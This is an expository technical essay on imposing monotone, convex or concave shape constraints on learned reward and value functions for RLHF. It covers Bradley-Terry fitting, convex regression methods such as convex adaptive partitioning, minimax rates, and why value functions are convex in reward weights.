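# Convex and monotone shape constraints for learned reward and value functions

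## Reward models, shape constraints and the meanings of "convex"

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's behaviour. Developers fit it to human or AI judgments of which behaviour is better, then train the system to score highly on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies regularly use it to turn language models into usable assistants. The reward model is usually a large neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights what it rewards.

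Statisticians can also learn a function from data by leaving its formula open and constraining its shape, for instance by requiring that it never decrease or that it curve in only one direction. A reward model like this might need less feedback and be easier to check. Whether it would also make sense as a reward depends on the shape chosen, and the word "convex" is confusing here because it has several uses that imply opposite shapes.

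### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data by having a judge mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and they fit a reward model to many such judgments. In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing responses.

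The judges supply winners and losers, not scores, so the second step needs an assumption that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score *r* and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and equal scores give an even chance. For each recorded comparison, training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the winner. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the average penalty over the dataset is small.

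The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so a fitted reward has no natural zero. This doesn't affect anything that follows, because adding a constant to a function doesn't change its shape.

The assumption fails, for example, when judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 70% probability, because no three scores can reproduce that pattern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the assumption fails, the usual fit finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that judges compare more often. If all three pairs are equally common, the closest model gives A, B and C the same score, so the reward does not reflect the cycle.

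Developers usually train the policy to maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, most often the policy as it stood before this step. The penalty is a multiple β of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers add it because the reward only approximates what people want, and training hard against it can raise the score while true quality falls (over-optimisation). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same method for diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators.

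### Why the network is hard to read

In the standard design, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) summarises, a transformer of the same type as the language model reads the prompt and the response, and only its output at the last token (word piece) is used as the score. The final step is simple. In the open Skywork reward model that Nadaf (2026) examined in *reward-lens*, the score is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers plus a constant. The difficulty is in those 4,096 numbers, which come out of 32 layers of non-linear computation and have no names.

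Because the score is a weighted sum, one can split it exactly into a contribution from each component of each layer. Nadaf tested whether these contributions identify the components that causally affect the score. For about 695 pairs of responses, Nadaf computed the contributions, then swapped each component's activity between the better and the worse response and measured how much the score changed. The size of a component's contribution was a poor guide to its measured effect, with an average rank correlation between the two of −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for a second model, ArmoRM.

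Researchers can also study a reward model through its outputs alone. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from one developer. Several identity groups ranked systematically low, which was presumably unintended and may be a side effect of training against harmful content. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference judgment combines many considerations into one verdict, and the resulting reward gives little indication of which ones mattered.

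### Monotone, convex and concave functions

A shape constraint restricts a function's form without specifying its formula. Samworth (2025), in *Nonparametric inference under shape constraints*, places this approach between two older ones: parametric methods, which assume a formula, such as a straight line, and estimate a few numbers, and nonparametric methods, which can follow almost any pattern but often need careful tuning. For example, Clifford Hildreth's corn study, published in 1954, estimated how output depends on nitrogen fertiliser, requiring only that more fertiliser never lowers the yield and that each extra unit adds no more than the last. Johnson and Jiang (2018), who recount the study in *Shape Constraints in Economics and Operations Research*, note that such constraints may bring no benefit as data grow without limit but often improve estimates from finite samples. This makes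 them attractive for learning rewards, where each data point requires a person's judgment.

Hildreth's first requirement makes the function **monotone**: raising one input while the others stay fixed never lowers the value. A hotel's overall rating that never drops when its cleanliness score goes up is monotone in cleanliness. In economic terms, more is never worse. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, defend the assumption on the ground that people can often be sure of an effect's direction when they have no idea of its size. A more novel paper should not be less likely to get into a conference, whatever novelty is worth. The class is also very wide, with room for thresholds and for criteria that matter only in combination. (Researchers have used "monotonicity" for a different property too: Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*,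 mean by it that reporting a preference should raise the preferred response's score relative to the other.)

A function is **convex** if its value at a mixture of two points is at most the same mixture of its values:

$$f(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \le \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(y), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The function *x*² is convex. Its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 4 and 9, so the steps grow from 1 to 3 to 5, which an economist would call increasing returns. A **concave** function is the negative of a convex one, so the defining inequality is reversed. The square root is concave, and over the same inputs its steps shrink from 1 to 0.41 to 0.32. These are diminishing returns, Hildreth's second requirement. A flat plane is both convex and concave. Curvature does not determine monotonicity, since −(*x* − 5)² is concave everywhere but rises up to 5 and falls after it.

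Economists have long treated utility as concave. *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017) reports that economic theory requires utility functions to be increasing and concave. *Acceleration Exists! Optimization Problems When Oracle Can Only Compare Objective Function Values* (2024) extends this from baskets of goods to the characteristics of a single product, such as the diagonal of a television. A bigger screen is better, but each added centimetre is worth less than the last. The argument assumes the law of diminishing marginal utility, so it is only as reliable as that law is for the given characteristic.

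Sydney Afriat's theorem justifies assuming concavity for shopping data, but the justification does not extend to pairwise comparisons. The theorem, as Johnson and Jiang give it, concerns a finite record of what a shopper bought at which prices. If any utility function explains the record (provided some slightly different basket is always better), then a continuous, increasing and concave one explains it too. An economist can therefore assume concavity without fitting the record any worse. This works because a shopper with a budget chooses from a set with a flat edge, and such choices can never show that the shopper likes a blend of two baskets less than either one. Pairwise comparisons can show this, because an experimenter may offer two extremes and a blend of them, and the judge may rank the blend last. For a reward model, then, concavity is a real assumption that the data may contradict.

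### A convex preference has a concave-looking reward

Economists also speak of convex preferences, and they mean something close to the opposite of a convex reward. A preference is convex if the options at least as good as any given one form a convex set, that is, a set containing every mixture of its members. Roughly, averages are no worse than extremes. The word describes the set of good options. The function that represents such a preference is quasi-concave, which means that a mixture never scores below the worse of its two ingredients:

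$$u(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \ge \min\{u(x), u(y)\}$$

In an invented example, each response gets two criterion scores, *t* for thoroughness and *b* for brevity, which cannot add up to more than 10.

| Reward | Shape | Value at *t*=10, *b*=0 | Value at *t*=8, *b*=2 | Value at *t*=5, *b*=5 | Convex preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t*² + *b*² | convex | 100 | 68 | 50 | no |
| *t* + *b* | both convex and concave | 10 | 10 | 10 | yes |
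| √*t* + √*b* | concave | 3.16 | 4.24 | 4.47 | yes |
| *t* × *b* | quasi-concave only | 0 | 16 | 25 | yes |

Every concave function is quasi-concave, but the reverse is false, as the product *t* × *b* shows. Doubling both scores quadruples the product, so returns increase along that line, but a blend still scores higher than the extremes. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) treats a slightly stricter form of quasi-concavity as a property of the preference itself and as weaker than concavity. The square root of *t* × *b* is concave and the product is not, but both rank every pair of responses identically, so rankings alone cannot distinguish them.

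Bradley-Terry data provide a little more information, because the model turns gaps between scores into probabilities. Suppose one response has 2 on both criteria and another has 1 on both. Under the square root, their scores are 2 and 1, and the better response should win 73% of the time. Under the product, their scores are 4 and 1, and it should win 95% of the time. The rate at which judges disagree therefore gives some information about curvature, but only if the logistic formula correctly describes how people err.

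### Where the maximum lies

The distinction matters because training pushes a policy towards whatever maximises the reward. Bauer's maximum principle states that a continuous convex function on a closed and bounded convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point, a point that does not lie between two others in the set. For a polygon, the extreme points are the corners, and every point is a weighted average of them. By convexity, the function's value at any point is at most the same weighted average of its values at the corners, which cannot exceed the largest corner value. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) also states the principle for quasi-convex functions, so the principle does not depend on exact curvature.

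In the example, the attainable scores for thoroughness (*t*) and brevity (*b*) form a triangle. The convex reward *t*² + *b*² is largest at two of the triangle's corners, where one score is at its maximum and the other is zero. The concave reward √*t* + √*b* is largest at *t* = *b* = 5. Concavity allows a balanced optimum but doesn't guarantee one, since 2*t* + *b* is also concave and is largest where thoroughness is at its maximum and brevity is zero.

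The shapes also differ in how easy they are to maximize. On a convex set, any local maximum of a concave function is also the global one, but a convex function may have a separate local maximum at each corner. With 1.1*t*² + *b*², a policy that starts out terse and improves by small steps ends at pure brevity with a score of 100, although pure thoroughness would score 110.

The argument requires a trade-off between the two criteria. If some response could score 10 on both, it would get the highest reward under every function in the table. The KL penalty also softens the result. The best policy under that penalty multiplies each response's original probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and rescales. The convex reward therefore raises the probability of the response at (10, 0) relative to the balanced one by a factor of *e*^(50/β), while the concave reward lowers it by a factor of *e*^(1.31/β). Under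 the convex reward, a penalised policy shifts towards the corners but need not end up there. For language models, even this shift is a deduction from the theorem, and it assumes that the attainable scores form something like a convex set.

When applied to rewards, "convex regression" should usually mean fitting a concave function. Hannah and Dunson (2011), in *Multivariate convex regression with adaptive partitioning*, list consumer preference among the functions that are often concave. Their method builds a convex function by taking the maximum of several planes, and they remark that it extends easily to concave functions. One flips the sign of the data, fits, and flips the sign back, which amounts to taking the minimum of the planes. The unflipped version suits costs, because subtracting a convex cost leaves a concave reward. It also suits certain value functions, which give the total future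 reward expected from a situation and can sometimes be proved convex.

### The need for meaningful coordinates

All these definitions assume that the inputs are numbers. Monotonicity requires an order that determines which of two inputs is higher, and convexity requires mixtures of inputs, such as a point 30% of the way from one to another. Raw text has neither such an order nor a way to form mixtures.

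For a shape constraint to help, its coordinates have to mean something to the person who imposes it. The Skywork model turns text into 4,096 internal numbers, and its score is a weighted sum of them. The score is therefore already both convex and concave in those numbers, but this makes it no easier to understand. Resource levels, such as Hildreth's fertiliser or the stock in a warehouse, are meaningful coordinates, and so are physical features such as a robot's speed or its distance from a person. For text, the most likely candidates are criterion scores, which measure how far a response shows one named property. Gaebler and colleagues drew up 329 such criteria from a published constitution for a language model and used AI judges to do the scoring.

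The choices of coordinates and shape depend on each other. Gaebler and colleagues score excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as two criteria, so that a higher number always means more of one behaviour. On a single scale from harsh to soft, the best response would be somewhere in the middle, which a concave reward can represent but a monotone one cannot.

Concavity also depends on how the scale is numbered, whereas monotonicity survives any renumbering that keeps the order. Kitch and Shah describe reviewers who rate a paper's contribution from 1 to 4 and who may care more about the step from 3 to 4 than about the step from 1 to 2, because they prize exceptional novelty. If the four levels are worth 0, 1, 3 and 6 to them, the pattern is convex. If the levels are renumbered as 1, 2, 5 and 10, the gain per point becomes 1, then 0.67, then 0.6, which is concave, even though the reviewers'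 preferences have not changed. A concave fit to criterion scores therefore involves an assumption about the grading scale as well as about the people using it. This is much less of a problem for inputs measured in physical units, such as kilograms of fertiliser.

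## Fitting a convex function by dividing the data into regions

Suppose each response comes with a few meaningful numbers and a score from a judge. The next task is to fit a convex function of those numbers to the scores. The same methods work for a concave reward with the signs flipped. Fitting to comparisons instead of scores requires a different measure of error, but the geometry stays the same.

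Most methods fit the function as the maximum of a set of planes. This works because a convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes, and the maximum of enough tangent planes approximates it as closely as needed. The methods differ in how many planes they allow and how they place them.

### One plane for every observation

The oldest method, the least-squares convex fit, gives each observation its own plane. For *n* observations with inputs *x*ᵢ and scores *y*ᵢ, it finds the fitted values *ŷ*ᵢ and slope vectors *g*ᵢ that solve

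$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y_j \ge \hat y_i + g_i^{\top}(x_j - x_i) \ \text{ for all } i \ne j$$

Each constraint requires the plane at observation *i* to pass at or below the fitted value at observation *j*. Each of the *n* planes has one constraint for every other observation, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) constraints, or 999,000 for 1,000 observations. The fitting problem is a quadratic programme (a squared objective with linear constraints), so a standard solver can find the best solution, and the user has no settings to tune. The prediction at a new point is the height of the highest plane there.

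The least-squares fit can be very inaccurate near the edges of the data. Hannah and Dunson drew 500 noisy observations of *x*₁² + *x*₂² on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. The true function is at most 2 there, but some of the fit's predictions reached 4,800.

A one-dimensional example shows why. The observations are at 1, 2 and 3, with values 1, 4 and 9. A convex function through these points must have a slope between 3 and 5 at 2, because there is an observation on each side. At 3 the slope must be at least 5, but it has no upper limit because there is no observation further right. A slope of 5,000 fits the data just as well and gives a prediction of 509 at 3.1. Predictions between observations cannot grow like this, because convexity means they cannot exceed a weighted average of the fitted values around them. The predictions of 4,800 must therefore come from the strip between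 the outermost observations and the edge of the square.

*Overfitting Reduction in Convex Regression* (2024) proves that near the boundary, the fit does not converge to the true function as the number of observations grows, and that its slopes there increase without limit. *Multivariate convex regression* (2016) notes that the fit does converge away from the boundary. But *A Computational Framework for Multivariate Convex Regression and its Variants* (2015) points out that with more than one input, a large proportion of the observations can lie near the boundary.

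A convex reward fitted this way could be far too high just beyond the data, which could draw a policy trained to maximise it away from the data. With the signs flipped, a concave reward would be far too low there and would push the policy back towards the data. That error is safer, though it could also keep the policy from finding good behaviour that no judge has yet scored.

The usual remedy is to limit the slopes. *A Computational Framework* caps the length of every slope vector. *Subgradient Regularized Multivariate Convex Regression at Scale* (2020) adds a penalty on the squared slopes to the objective, and reports lower test error than without the penalty. The best penalty weight was about 10⁻³ on synthetic data and between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ on real data, so the method no longer has the advantage of needing no tuning. Hannah and Dunson tried similar penalties but abandoned them because testing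 each setting required solving the whole slow programme again.

### Convex adaptive partitioning, step by step

Hannah and Dunson's method, convex adaptive partitioning (CAP), uses far fewer planes and fits each one to many observations.

1. Put all observations in one region and fit one plane to them by ordinary least squares.
2. For each region and each input, try cutting the region at several evenly spaced values of that input (ten by default). Fit a new plane on each side of every cut.
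3. For each candidate cut, take the maximum of all the planes and compute its mean squared error over the whole dataset. Keep the cut with the lowest error.
4. Reassign each observation to whichever plane is highest at that point, and fit the planes again to these new regions. Keep the refitted version only if every region still has a minimum number of observations.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no region is large enough to divide. Then choose among the saved models, which have one plane, two planes and so on.

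Steps 3 and 4 distinguish CAP from an ordinary decision tree with a plane in each leaf. In a tree, each plane applies only inside its own region. CAP takes the maximum over all the planes, so a steep plane from one region may also be the highest in a neighbouring region and replace the plane fitted there. A cut that improves the fit locally can therefore make the whole function fit worse, so CAP evaluates every cut by the global error. It then refits each plane to the observations where that plane is the highest.

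The minimum region size protects against noise. A plane fitted to a handful of observations can be extremely steep, and taking a maximum picks out the most extreme plane. Hannah and Dunson recommend a minimum of *n*/(3 log *n*), with the natural logarithm. That is about 27 observations per region when *n* is 500, which allows at most 18 planes, and about 362 when *n* is 10,000, which allows at most 27.

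For example, suppose *x* takes the values −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and *y* = *x*², which gives 9, 4, 1, 1, 4 and 9. The best single line is flat at 4.67 and has a mean squared error of 10.89. A cut between 1 and 2 gives two lines whose maximum has an error of 2.10, and the mirror-image cut has the same error. A cut at zero gives −3.33 − 4*x* on the left and −3.33 + 4*x* on the right, with an error of 0.22, so CAP keeps it. Refitting changes nothing, because each line is already the higher one on its own side.

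To choose the number of planes, one could leave out each observation in turn, refit, and see how well the model predicts the missing value. Hannah and Dunson approximate this with generalised cross-validation, which needs no refitting. With *p* inputs and |*C*ᵢ| observations in the region of observation *i*, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i - \hat f(x_i)}{1 - (p+1)/|C_i|}\right)^2$$

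A plane has *p* + 1 coefficients, so the formula inflates the errors most in small regions, where the plane has the most freedom to follow the data. In the example, one line scores 24.5 and two lines score 2.0, so CAP chooses two. Leaving each point out in turn, with the regions held fixed, gives 31.2 and 3.0, so the approximation underestimates the error here but ranks the models correctly. Hannah and Dunson found that generalised cross-validation tends to choose fewer planes than full cross-validation on small problems. They suggest the full version for such problems, which would include learning a reward from a few hundred judgments.

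The two-line model predicts −3.33 at zero, where there is no observation and the true value is 0. Every convex function that passes through all six points has a value between −2 and 1 at zero, so the approximation error has taken the model outside the range that the data and convexity allow. With the signs flipped to give a concave reward, the fit would put the peak in the right place but at a height of 3.33 instead of 0. A fit with too few planes tends to overstate a concave reward where the planes meet, and training moves the policy toward the ridges and peaks that form there.

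A third line would allow an exact fit. Lines fitted to the observations at −3 and −2, at −1 and 1, and at 2 and 3 pass through all six points and predict 1 at zero. CAP cannot find these lines if every region must keep at least two observations, because it only divides existing regions and its first cut leaves three observations on each side, too few to divide again. CAP makes the best cut available at each step, but the final set of regions may not be the best possible.

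### Running cost, guarantees and tests

CAP's main practical advantage is speed. Hannah and Dunson give its run time with *p* inputs and *n* observations as on the order of *p*(*p* + 1)² *n* log *n* log log *n*, so for a fixed number of inputs it grows only a little faster than the number of observations. For the least-squares fit, their 2011 preprint gives a run time that grows as *n*³, while the published paper gives *n*⁵. In their timings with five inputs, doubling the observations from 500 to 1,000 raised the least-squares run time from under 4 minutes to 43, a factor of 11.5. That is closer to the 8 that *n*³ implies than to the 32 that *n*⁵ implies. CAP took 1.3 seconds on the same 1,000 observations and 9.3 seconds on 10,000. Fast CAP, a variant that cuts along random directions and stops once the cross-validation score has risen twice in a row, took 2.1 seconds on 10,000.

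These timings are old, and Kur, Gao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Convex Regression in Multidimensions* that later algorithms compute the least-squares fit for much larger problems. Speed is also a weak argument when each data point takes a person's time and there are only a few hundred. Accuracy matters more, and the two synthetic tests are informative about it.

The first test has five inputs and the target (*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + *x*₃)² − *x*₄ + 0.25*x*₅², with noise of standard deviation 1. The second has ten inputs, but its target is the exponential of a single weighted sum of them, with a tenth of the noise. Hannah and Dunson drew ten training sets of each size and measured the mean squared distance from the true function. The comparison includes Gaussian processes, a flexible general-purpose method with no convexity constraint.

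| Test and method | *n* = 100 | *n* = 500 | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, CAP | 1.59 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.063 |
| Test 1, least-squares convex fit | 15.8 | 18.1 | 9,862 | over 90 minutes |
| Test 1, Gaussian process | 8.5 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Test 2, CAP | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.0018 | 0.0007 |
| Test 2, least-squares convex fit | 0.63 | 31.2 | over 90 minutes | over 90 minutes |
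| Test 2, Gaussian process | 0.011 | 0.0039 | 0.0027 | 0.0076 |

On the first test, CAP is much more accurate than the least-squares fit, which often has a larger error than the roughly 11.3 that comes from always predicting the true average. Both methods impose convexity, so convexity alone cannot explain CAP's success, and the small number of planes matters at least as much.

In the second test, CAP had higher error than the Gaussian process with up to 500 observations and lower error only at 1,000, so it may be a poor choice when data is scarce. CAP and Fast CAP had identical errors at 100 and 200 observations, which suggests that the data supported only a very small model, too simple to fit the curve well.

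Hannah and Dunson also measured how much refitting and choosing cuts by global error each contribute to CAP's accuracy. Their baseline was a tree that chooses cuts by local error, never refits, and takes the maximum of its planes at the end. On the first test, with 10,000 observations, refitting alone reduced the baseline's error by 70%, choosing cuts by global error alone reduced it by 19%, and CAP, which does both, reduced it by 81%. On the second test, CAP was no better than the baseline at 100 and 200 observations and 17% worse at 500, but at least 70% better from 1,000 onwards.

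On real data, CAP gained little in average accuracy but avoided a large error where records were scarce. Hannah and Dunson predicted the weekly wages of 25,361 men from their years of education and experience. Wages are roughly concave in experience but not in years of education, so they used 1.2 raised to the number of years of education as the input instead. Whether a function is concave depends on how its inputs are scaled. CAP's typical error was $386 a week, the same as for one unconstrained method and barely below the $389 of a support vector machine, a general-purpose learner. But the support vector machine predicted that a man with no education and no experience would earn about 150% more than a high-school graduate with no experience. Few records lie in that region, so the mistake barely affected its average error. CAP's surface had no such bump. If a reward model had a similar bump,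 its average error on ordinary cases would not reveal it, but a policy might find it during training.

CAP also provably converges to the true function everywhere, including at the boundary, where the least-squares fit fails. The proof assumes that the inputs lie in a closed and bounded set, that the true function is smooth with limited slopes, and that large errors in the data are rare. The inputs in each region must be spread out enough to determine a plane, and the regions must shrink towards zero width as data accumulate, while each keeps enough observations.

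The theorem assumes that the algorithm's regions will shrink, which can take an enormous amount of data. At 10,000 observations, the recommended setting allows at most 27 regions. If there were ten inputs and the regions were equal, each region would still span about 72% of the range of every input. The theorem is reassuring about the limit of infinite data, but it helps little in judging a reward fitted to a few thousand scores.

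A surface made of a few planes also has sharp edges, and its optimum lies on one of them. Hannah and Dunson note that the optimum's location is less stable for such a surface than for an average of several randomised fits. Averaging preserves convexity, but it multiplies the number of planes that someone checking the function would have to read.

### Other ways to place the planes

CAP adds planes one at a time, but Magnani and Boyd (2008), in *Convex piecewise-linear fitting*, fix the number at the start. Their method divides the data into *k* groups, fits a plane to each, reassigns every observation to the plane that is highest at that point, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It closely resembles *k*-means clustering, with planes in place of cluster centres.

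The procedure may never converge. Magnani and Boyd give an example with five points, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, whose values are 0, 1, 3, 1 and 0. With two planes, the procedure alternates endlessly between two poor fits from many starting positions. The data form a peak, which no convex function can follow, and the best convex fit is the constant 1. They report that the method usually converges on real data, and they advise running it from several starting points and keeping the best result. On the wage data, the method sometimes fitted a plane to outliers, and its average error was $10,156 a week, compared with $386 for CAP. CAP's minimum region size is meant to prevent it from fitting planes to outliers.

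Ghosh, Pananjady and colleagues (2019), in *Max-Affine Regression*, analyse the same alternating method on the assumption that the true function really is the maximum of *k* planes. Finding the best *k* planes is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. From a good enough starting point, however, the alternating method homes in on the true planes at a geometric rate, with a final squared error in the coefficients of about

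$$\frac{\sigma^2 k d}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the true planes. Here *d* is the number of inputs and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. For inputs from a normal distribution, they also show how to find such a start. They first estimate the few directions in which the function varies, then try random planes within those directions only. The number of random trials needed depends on the number of planes and not on the number of inputs.

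The result depends heavily on the initial estimate, and later work has not removed this problem. Kim, Bahmani and Lee (2021), in *Max-Linear Regression by Scalable and Guaranteed Convex Programming*, turn the task into a linear programme, which has no bad local solutions. The programme still needs an initial estimate, and their experiments used the true answer with slight noise added. It performed better than the alternating method on noisy data when observations were limited, but it has a bias that more data does not remove.

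Input-convex neural networks are a more flexible option. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2017), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, compute each layer from the layer before it, *z*, and from the original input *x*:

$$z_{\text{next}} = g(Az + Bx + c)$$

Each layer has its own weights *A* and *B*, constants *c* and function *g*. The output is convex in *x* if all the layer-to-layer weights *A* are non-negative and every *g* is convex and non-decreasing, as the common choice *g*(*a*) = max(0, *a*) is. These conditions are sufficient because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a convex, non-decreasing function of a convex function. The weights *B*, which connect the original input directly to each layer, may have any sign, and these connections restore some of the flexibility that the restriction on *A* removes.

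Amos and colleagues also describe a version that is convex in some inputs and unrestricted in others. Negating its output could give a reward that is concave in a response's criterion scores, with trade-offs among the scores that depend freely on the prompt. The prompt also rescales each criterion score, and may change its sign, before the weights *B* apply. If the combined weight on every score is zero or negative for every prompt, the negated output also never falls when a criterion score rises.

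An input-convex network guarantees the reward's curvature, but nobody could read its planes one by one as they could with CAP. Magnani and Boyd point out that even a simpler form, a sum of terms that are each the larger of two planes, can become much longer when written as a single maximum. Twenty such terms can expand to 2²⁰ planes, about a million.

### How much data convexity saves

Statisticians measure the difficulty of a fitting problem by its minimax rate. This is how fast the error of the best possible method shrinks with *n* when the true function is the hardest one in the class. For convex functions with bounded values and bounded slopes, Kur and colleagues give the rate for mean squared error as

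$$n^{-4/(d+4)}$$

and Kur and Putterman (2022), in *Efficient Minimax Optimal Estimators For Multivariate Convex Regression*, give the same exponent. The least-squares convex fit achieves it, up to logarithmic factors, for up to four inputs. From five inputs upwards its worst-case error shrinks only like *n*^(−2/*d*). Kur and colleagues prove that this is not an artefact of loose analysis, and that limiting the slopes does not repair it. Limiting the values does not repair it either when the domain has flat sides, like a cube.

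The next table shows what these rates imply, ignoring constants. The figure of 89 inputs stands for a long checklist of criteria.

| Inputs | Best possible rate | Error at *n* = 1,000, relative to *n* = 1 | Extra data needed to halve the error | The same for least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *n*^(−0.67) | 0.01 | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 | *n*^(−0.29) | 0.14 | 11 times | 32 times |
| 89 | *n*^(−0.043) | 0.74 | 10 million times | 25 trillion times |

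Convexity makes it possible to learn a function of two inputs from little feedback. Learning a function of ten inputs takes a lot of feedback, but not an unreasonable amount. With 89 inputs, convexity alone does not usefully reduce the feedback needed, whatever the algorithm.

People's preferences may be much simpler than the worst-case convex function. If the true function consists of *k* planes, the least-squares error for ten inputs shrinks like (*k*/*n*)^0.4, so halving it takes 5.7 times the data instead of the 32 times needed in the worst case. If a method assumes *k* planes from the start, twice the data is enough to halve the error for any number of inputs, under Ghosh and colleagues' formula. Kur and Putterman constructed the first estimators that achieve the best rate in polynomial time for five or more inputs, and these also adapt to functions with few planes. But the estimators'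 run time grows like *n* to a power proportional to *d*, and Kur and Putterman call the result mainly a proof of concept.

Kur and Putterman also note that nobody knows whether CAP achieves the best rate. Hannah and Dunson's tests are encouraging, because the error fell at a rate that matched the number of directions in which the target varied (three of five in the first test, one of ten in the second) rather than the total number of inputs. The proven bounds for this family of methods are weaker. *Adaptively Partitioning Max-Affine Estimators for Convex Regression* (2022) proves a bound for a related estimator, but this bound only matches the rate for functions that have bounded slopes and need not be convex.

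### Data points that are not mixtures of one another

Convexity constrains a function little in high dimension because it restricts the function only at weighted averages of other points. If no observation is a weighted average of the others, a convex function can fit any labels exactly.

When no observation is a mixture of the others, each one lies strictly further out than the rest in some direction. A plane can match the label at that observation and slope downwards towards the others, steeply enough to pass below all their labels. The maximum of these planes, one for each observation, is convex and matches every label exactly. The quadratic programme can therefore satisfy all *n*(*n* − 1) constraints with no error, even if the labels are random numbers.

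Yes/no scores are always in this position, because a response judged on *d* yes/no criteria is a corner of a *d*-dimensional cube, and no corner is a mixture of other corners. The plane for observation *i* is that observation's label minus *t* times the number of criteria on which a response differs from it, where *t* is the gap between the highest and lowest labels.

Suppose there are two criteria and judges like responses that meet exactly one of them. The convex function |*x*₁ − *x*₂| gives 1 to those responses and 0 to the others. If judges instead like responses that meet both or neither, the convex function |*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1| fits. Flipping signs shows that a concave function can also fit either pattern. Errors could occur only if responses with identical scores had different labels.

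Convexity also puts no limit on the predicted reward of a response with a new combination of yes/no answers, because that response is another corner and the same argument applies. This would be true even if judges had labeled a million responses on 89 criteria. Graded scores are better, because a response with middling scores can be a mixture of others, and convexity then limits its reward. But as the number of criteria grows, more responses are extreme in some direction, and fewer are mixtures.

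A different constraint is then needed, such as a bound on the slopes. If no single criterion can move the reward by more than 2 points, two responses that differ on three criteria can differ in reward by at most 6 points. This bound restricts the fit on yes/no data, but convexity adds no further restriction, because the formula above with *t* set to 2 fits any labels that respect the bound.

Monotonicity also restricts the reward function. A response that meets every criterion another meets, and some more, may not receive a lower reward. Requiring concavity as well again adds no restriction, since some concave and monotone function fits any set of yes/no labels that respects this order. Hannah and Dunson mention that CAP can impose monotonicity by requiring every slope to be zero or positive.

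The order ranks few pairs of responses. If 89 criteria were independent coin tosses, the chance that one of two responses met every criterion the other met would be about 1 in 66 billion. Real criteria overlap a lot, so the actual chance should be much higher, but it depends on the criteria and the responses.

The direction of curvature matters again when the number of planes is limited, because a minimum of three planes and a maximum of three planes can fit different labels. Three planes over 89 criteria have 270 coefficients, too few to reproduce thousands of arbitrary labels. With noise of variance 1, Ghosh and colleagues' formula suggests about 2,700 scored responses for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The formula is only a rough guide for yes/no scores, since their example inputs are continuous. It also assumes that three planes can describe what the judges want,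 which is a far stronger claim about people than convexity.

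## Value functions whose convexity can be proved

A value function gives the total expected future reward. For some value functions, convexity follows from the definition of the problem, so imposing it adds no false assumption. The shape of a value function depends on which quantity varies, such as the reward weights, the probabilities of hidden facts, the available resources or the current state.

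### Reward weights

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from people. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of the feature totals it collects over time, usually with later steps discounted. These totals are called successor features (*Robust Successor Features*, 2026). They depend on the policy but not on the weights, so each policy's value is a linear function of the weights. The best achievable value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex in the weights.

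For example, suppose there are two policies with feature totals (3, 0) and (1, 1), and the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*. The first policy earns 3*w*, and the second earns *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1. The best value is max(3*w*, 1), which is flat up to *w* = 1/3 and then rises with slope 3. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the general result without listing policies, by showing that each iteration of the standard algorithm for computing the best value preserves the convexity inequality.

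Convexity in the weights means that finding out what someone wants before acting never lowers the expected value, as long as finding out doesn't itself reduce the reward. Suppose a weight *w* is equally likely to be 0 or 2/3. A system that learns *w* before choosing a policy gets a value of 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, while one that has to choose without knowing *w* can expect only 1.

The same argument applies to a language model whose reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores. The KL penalty depends on the policy but not on the weights, so each policy's value is still a plane as a function of the weights, and the maximum over policies is still convex. The features can be non-linear functions of the scores, such as √*t* and √*b* for thoroughness and brevity. But the value's convexity in the weights gives no reason to expect the reward to be convex or concave in the scores.

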